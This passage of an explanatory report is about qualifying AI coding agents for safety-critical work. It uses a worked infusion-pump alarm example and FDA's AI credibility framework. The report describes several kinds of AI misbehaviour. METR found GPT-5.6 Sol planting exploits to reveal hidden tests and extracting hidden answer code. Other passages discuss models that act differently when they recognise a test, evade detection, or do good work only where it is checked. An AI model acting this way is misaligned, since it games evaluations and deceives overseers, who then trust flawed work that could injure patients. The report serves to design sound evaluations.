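Some of these disputes are about measurable facts. Bowkis and colleagues claim that reviewers find errors less easily in AI-produced research than in human research. To test this, researchers could collect flawed papers of both kinds, match them for difficulty and have experts review them without knowing whether an AI or a human wrote each one. The flaws should be naturally occurring rather than planted, and a slower check should already have found them.

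Researchers could also measure whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, using Kirgis and colleagues' design with strong papers as well as weak ones. The same experiment would provide evidence on Leike's claim if it compared how often a model produces an acceptable paper with how often it correctly recognises one.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for judgements that nobody can currently check. One is tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, which can be used to test which methods help non-experts reach the right answer. The other is finished research projects whose outcomes are known but which a model can't have seen in training. One team could also have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find.

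Developers can also measure how closely AI errors are related, at least on questions with known answers. They could give several agents the same past research questions and count how often the agents reach the same wrong conclusion. If people reach the same wrong conclusion just as often, the third of the five reasons would be much weaker.

Such measurements can't establish that an assumption will still hold for a system more capable than any researchers have tested. In the ten-paper example, the 10% chance that the system could recognise a test was a guess. Experiments on weaker models could improve that guess, but a more capable system might recognise tests that those models didn't. People who have read the same research could reasonably put the figure at 2% or 40%, and the final estimate would then range from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 11.

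## Assessing the AI producer and combining that with the checks

The pump company has an easier problem than a developer trying to predict how a future AI system will behave, because it can give its agent past alarm changes and count how many the agent gets wrong. The engineer can then use a measured defect rate instead of a guess, although that rate can easily be too low.

### Qualifying a model for one use

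A qualification applies to one producer doing one kind of work. The pump company could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the producer. Record the model version, the instructions, the tools, the effort setting and the number of attempts the agent may make.
2. Define the range of tasks. "Changes of up to 200 lines to the battery alarm code" is narrow enough to test, but "pump software" is not.
3. Collect representative tasks for which the company can tell sound work from defective work.
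4. Set the pass level from the consequences of a defect, before anyone sees a result.
5. Run the agent under the same conditions as real work, and examine every result more thoroughly than usual.
6. Keep measuring after the agent starts real work.
7. Repeat the test when the model, the instructions, the tools or the range of tasks changes.

Past work is the easiest source of tasks. For their automotive coding assistant, Zinovyeva and colleagues extracted more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code and paired each with the requirements it had to meet. They grouped the functions by complexity and held back 822 for evaluation. They also scored the engineers' versions of those 822 as a human baseline. The pump company needs a baseline too, because an agent that gets 6% of changes wrong may still do better than its staff.

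Zinovyeva and colleagues kept only functions whose documentation was complete enough to specify what the code should do. This makes the results easier to judge, but a company that does the same won't test the agent on its badly documented code, where the agent may do worst.

The company should judge each result against the requirements rather than against the old human version of the change, because the agent may write sound code that looks quite different, and the human version may contain a fault. It should use tests the agent has not seen and a slow review by someone who knows the pump.

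To set the pass level, the company has to decide how much harm it can tolerate. Suppose it makes 50 changes to alarm code a year and thinks that one defective change in ten would injure a patient before anyone corrected it. If it will tolerate no more than one such injury in 200 years, at most one accepted change in 1,000 may be defective. If the checks miss 2% of the agent's defects, the producer defect rate must be below about 4.8% by the residual defect formula. For the wording of a help screen, the company might tolerate one defective change in 50, and with the same checks, an agent that got half its changes wrong would be good enough.

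The test has to show that the agent's true defect rate is below the 4.8% limit, and the measured rate alone can't do that. If six of 200 test changes are defective, the measured rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be nearly 6%, so the agent fails. If three are defective, the true rate is plausibly no higher than 3.8%, so the agent passes.

### What makes the evidence misleading

The agent may already know the answers to the test. OpenAI found that leading models had memorised some of the human fixes in a public benchmark. The pump company's code is private, but the agent might find the old fix in the project's history or in a later version of the same file. The company should remove both before the test. It can also compare results on changes made before and after the model's training ended. If the agent gets 2% of the older changes wrong and 8% of the newer ones, the company should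 rely on the 8% figure.

An average can also hide uneven ability. Suppose the agent gets 12 of the 200 test changes wrong, or 6%, and that 190 of the 200 concern the countdown and ten concern battery swaps. If it failed seven countdown changes (3.7%) and five swap changes (50%), the 6% is much too low for swaps. Ten tasks are too few to measure the swap error rate precisely, but five failures among them are enough to show that the agent should not write swap code yet.

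A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. For example, an agent that finds a folder called "simulated_pump" might skip the code that handles a real loudspeaker, because no real loudspeaker is present. The company can mix test tasks into the agent's ordinary work, label them the same way and discard the resulting work. It can also compare how often the usual checks reject the agent's changes in each setting. If they reject 3% in the test and 9% in real work, the test result is probably too favourable.

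The agent may also cheat, and the measured result can then depend almost entirely on how the testers score the cheating. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test set has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

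METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

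| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions because of their review.

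The pump company could face the same problem. If another 30 of its 200 test changes had passed only because the agent read the expected answers, the agent's defect rate would be 6% with those 30 counted as sound, 7% with them left out and 21% with them counted as defective. The company should use the 21% figure until it has blocked access to the answers and rerun the 30 tasks, because the agent would have no answers to read in real work.

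METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a result from one set of instructions may not hold for another. METR also warns against being too reassured if a future model shows far fewer visible problems, because it may have learned to avoid detection.

### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

The hazard analysis of a new pump has no answer key, so the company has to infer how well the agent does such work from how well it does similar work that people can check.

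Hazard analyses of different pumps could provide a scale of difficulty:

| Pump | How well people can check the analysis |
|---|---|
| In hospitals for 15 years | Well, because fault reports have revealed most of the hazards |
| In hospitals for two years | Fairly well, if a team of specialists spends a month searching |
| Not yet on sale | Poorly |

The company would develop its instructions for the agent using only the 15-year-old pumps. Suppose the agent finds 80% of the known serious hazards in those pumps. Before testing it on the two-year-old pumps, the company writes down the share of serious hazards it expects the agent to find, such as 70%. If the specialists then show that the agent found 68%, the company has some reason to trust its predictions. If the figure is 40%, the company has no good basis for predicting how the agent will do on the new pump.

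One correct prediction is weak evidence, so the company should repeat the exercise on other products. The new pump may also differ in ways that none of the tests covered. For example, if it is the first one that nurses can control wirelessly, success on the older pumps is little evidence that the agent would notice a lost connection. The result for the oldest pumps may also be too high, because a model can learn about public recalls in training.

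Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of inference always ends in a prediction, because people can't measure performance on the hard task directly. They also observe that false proofs, overselling of unfinished work and cheating appear to get worse as tasks get harder. If so, a company that assumes the agent will be as honest about a hard analysis as about an easy one will trust it too much.

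Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks studying how AI systems behave across many tasks can be an extremely powerful guide, even for someone who can see little of what happens inside them, as long as the systems aren't deliberately distorting the evidence. Behavior is weak evidence if a model might deceive, because it could do good work where people can check it and bad work where they can't.

### FDA's framework for AI in drug decisions

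In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a procedure much like the one above in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The document covers AI models that produce information or data for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as tasks such as drafting a submission when they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

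FDA defines *credibility* as trust in a model's performance for a particular *context of use*, meaning the model's specific role in answering a question. Its framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the answer.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
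5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

*Model risk* combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how serious a wrong answer would be.

In FDA's first example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other example, a model inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check the fill level. A wrong fill level could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a representative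 sample from each batch by other means, which lowers the model's influence, so FDA rates the model risk as medium.

The vial example shows how a downstream check can partly replace evidence about the producer. The check lowers the rating from high to medium but not to low, because a wrongly filled vial is just as harmful regardless of how it was inspected. DO-178C goes further and does not require a company to qualify a tool if the company verifies all of its output. The vial manufacturer measures only a sample, so it still needs some evidence about the model.

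FDA asks for more evidence and stricter pass levels as the model risk rises, but sets no numerical thresholds. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example from a different clinical trial or different batches. Every performance estimate needs a confidence interval. If a person works with the model, the test should measure how well the two perform together. For the pump company, if an engineer normally corrects the agent's drafts, the qualification should include her corrections.

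FDA lists five ways to proceed if the evidence falls short. The company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model. It can test the model more rigorously or develop it with more data. It can also add controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or narrow the proposed use. The company should monitor the performance of a model in use and decide in advance what would trigger a new test. If the model changes, the company may have to repeat only some of the steps, depending on how much the change affects performance.

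The framework is a nonbinding draft, which a 2026 timeline in Drug Discovery News lists as "still pending finalization". Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among FDA's leaders had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. FDA and the European Medicines Agency have also developed ten broader principles, which FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists under January 2026.

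The draft was not written for pump software, and FDA refers device makers to its guidance on devices. FDA's thinking about generative AI in devices is at an earlier stage. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper concerns devices that contain generative AI, so it would not apply to a pump merely because an AI agent wrote some of the pump's code.

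Two of its ideas would still help the pump company. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians train and earn credentials. A device would first undergo broad tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, and its maker would then confirm that it works under realistic conditions. One way to do this is *shadow deployment*, in which a system does real work but nobody acts on the result. The pump company could have its agent attempt every alarm change for three months while engineers write the versions that go into pumps, and then compare the two versions.

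FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in a model that another company supplies. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. The pump company could require its vendor to announce updates and run the same 20 tasks every week to look for unannounced ones. FDA's discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so firm rules may take a long time.

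### Deciding on the pump's alarm change

The engineer now has to decide what to do with the forty lines of countdown code and the hazard analysis that the agent wrote for the same change. The numbers in this example are invented.

She starts with the hazard analysis, because a hazard missing from it would probably also be missing from the requirements she uses to check the code. She and a nurse make their own list before opening the agent's. They find 20 hazards and the agent finds 15, with 12 in common. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 25, so about two hazards are missing from the combined list of 23, and probably more if both searches overlooked the same obscure ones.

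The agent missed eight of the 20 hazards that the engineer and the nurse found, so the company does not rely on the agent's analysis alone but uses the combined list. Two hazards on that list lead to new requirements. One, which the agent missed, is that the countdown would use the old battery's charge after a swap. The other, which only the agent listed, is that a nurse would turn down the volume at night and then not hear the battery alarm.

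The agent wrote its code before these requirements existed, so passing the earlier tests is no evidence that the code meets them. The company has a staff engineer write the code for both requirements, because the agent failed half of its test changes on swaps and the company never tested it on volume control. A different engineer reviews the staff engineer's code. The agent's forty lines now only have to handle the countdown, and the company tests the finished alarm as a whole.

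Next, the company sets a limit on defective changes for each of the two pumps that would run the code. On the older pump, it expects one in ten defective changes to injure a patient, so it allows one in 1,000 changes to be defective, as before. The newer pump has a separate circuit that sounds a buzzer when the battery voltage is low, without using the software or its battery gauge. The company expects one in 100 defective changes to injure a patient on this pump, so it can allow one in 100 changes to be defective for the same risk of injury.

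The agent failed on seven of 190 countdown changes, a rate of 3.7%, but its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. To measure its checks, the company put 100 defective countdown changes through its held-back tests, a simulated battery test and an expert review. Some were the agent's own failures and the rest contained planted defects. Two got past all three checks, so the measured joint miss rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be 6%.

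The table combines these figures, assuming no false alarms.

| Case | Producer's defect rate | Joint miss rate | Residual defect rate | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pump, best estimates | 3.7% | 2% | 0.08% | 0.1% | Not settled |
| Older pump, cautious values | 7% | 6% | 0.45% | 0.1% | Reject |
| Newer pump, cautious values | 7% | 6% | 0.45% | 1% | Accept |
| Newer pump, if the agent also wrote the swap code | 78% | 6% | 18% | 1% | Reject |
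| Older pump, with an agent that made no errors in 300 countdown changes | 1% | 6% | 0.06% | 0.1% | Accept |

The company accepts the countdown code for the newer pump but rejects the same code for the older one. The best estimates would just meet the older pump's limit, but the company can't show that they are right. Using both cautious values is stricter than 95% confidence, since the two rates are unlikely to be that high at once. The company prefers to be strict because the alarm protects patients.

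More tests of the same kind would not easily change the verdict on the older pump. With ten times as many test changes and ten times as many known defects, and the same rates of failure, the cautious residual defect rate would still be about 0.13%. The company would do better to change something:

- **The agent.** A more reliable one could meet the limit with the same checks, as in the last row of the table. But the company measured its miss rate partly on the old agent's defects. If the new agent's rarer mistakes are harder to find, the 6% is too low, so the company would have to measure it again.
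- **The checks.** If the countdown logic is simple enough, a computer could test every combination of charge, alarm stage and button press, though the company would still need other checks for timing faults and for the battery gauge.
- **The consequence.** Adding the buzzer circuit to the older pump would raise its limit to 1%, and the present evidence would be enough.

The evidence about the agent changes the decision in this example. If the company had never tested the agent and had to allow for a defect rate of 50%, the cautious residual defect rate would be almost 6%, and the company would have to reject the code for both pumps.

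### When to reject without a calculation

If a reviewer finds that the code breaks a requirement, she rejects that version whatever the table shows. The agent may repair it, but the repaired version counts as another attempt and has to go through every check again, with a new held-back test. The company should allow no more attempts than it did in the qualification, because the measured defect rate applies only under that limit.

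She should also reject the change if the vendor has replaced the model since the qualification, at least until the company has tested the new one. If the agent edited the tests or read the held-back ones, the company has to reject the change and look for the same behaviour in its earlier trials, because the 3.7% may be too low. If the expert reviewer can't explain what a line does, or had only ten minutes for a review that takes an hour, the company has not done the check whose miss rate it measured.

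### What to record

An April 2026 FDA warning letter shows what can happen when a company can't explain how it accepted AI-written work. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* says the letter went to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When inspectors found gaps in how the manufacturer had validated its processes, its representatives allegedly said the AI had not alerted them to the requirements. Mondaq advises companies to keep records showing that human reviewers actively find and fix gaps in AI output, which a signature alone would not show.

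For the alarm change, the record should let another engineer repeat the decision. It would include:

- the model version, instructions, tools and effort setting, and how many attempts the agent made
- the requirements and the combined hazard list, with who found each hazard
- the limit for each pump, the reasoning behind it and the date the company set it
- the qualification results for each kind of task, including any cheating and how the company scored it
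- each check, who did it, how long it took and what it found
- any departure from the plan
- the verdict for each pump, and the name of the person who accepted the risk

The record should also list what would reopen the decision, such as a change to the producer or a new hazard. Another trigger could be the number of defects the checks find in the agent's later work. If the agent still gets 3.7% of countdown changes wrong, about two of the next 60 should be defective. The chance of six or more is only about 2%, so if the checks find six, the company should stop accepting the agent's changes and test it again.

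A fault that a hospital reports is more serious, because it got past every check. The company should find out why each check missed it, search for the same fault in the agent's other accepted changes, and add it to the known defects it uses to measure its miss rate.
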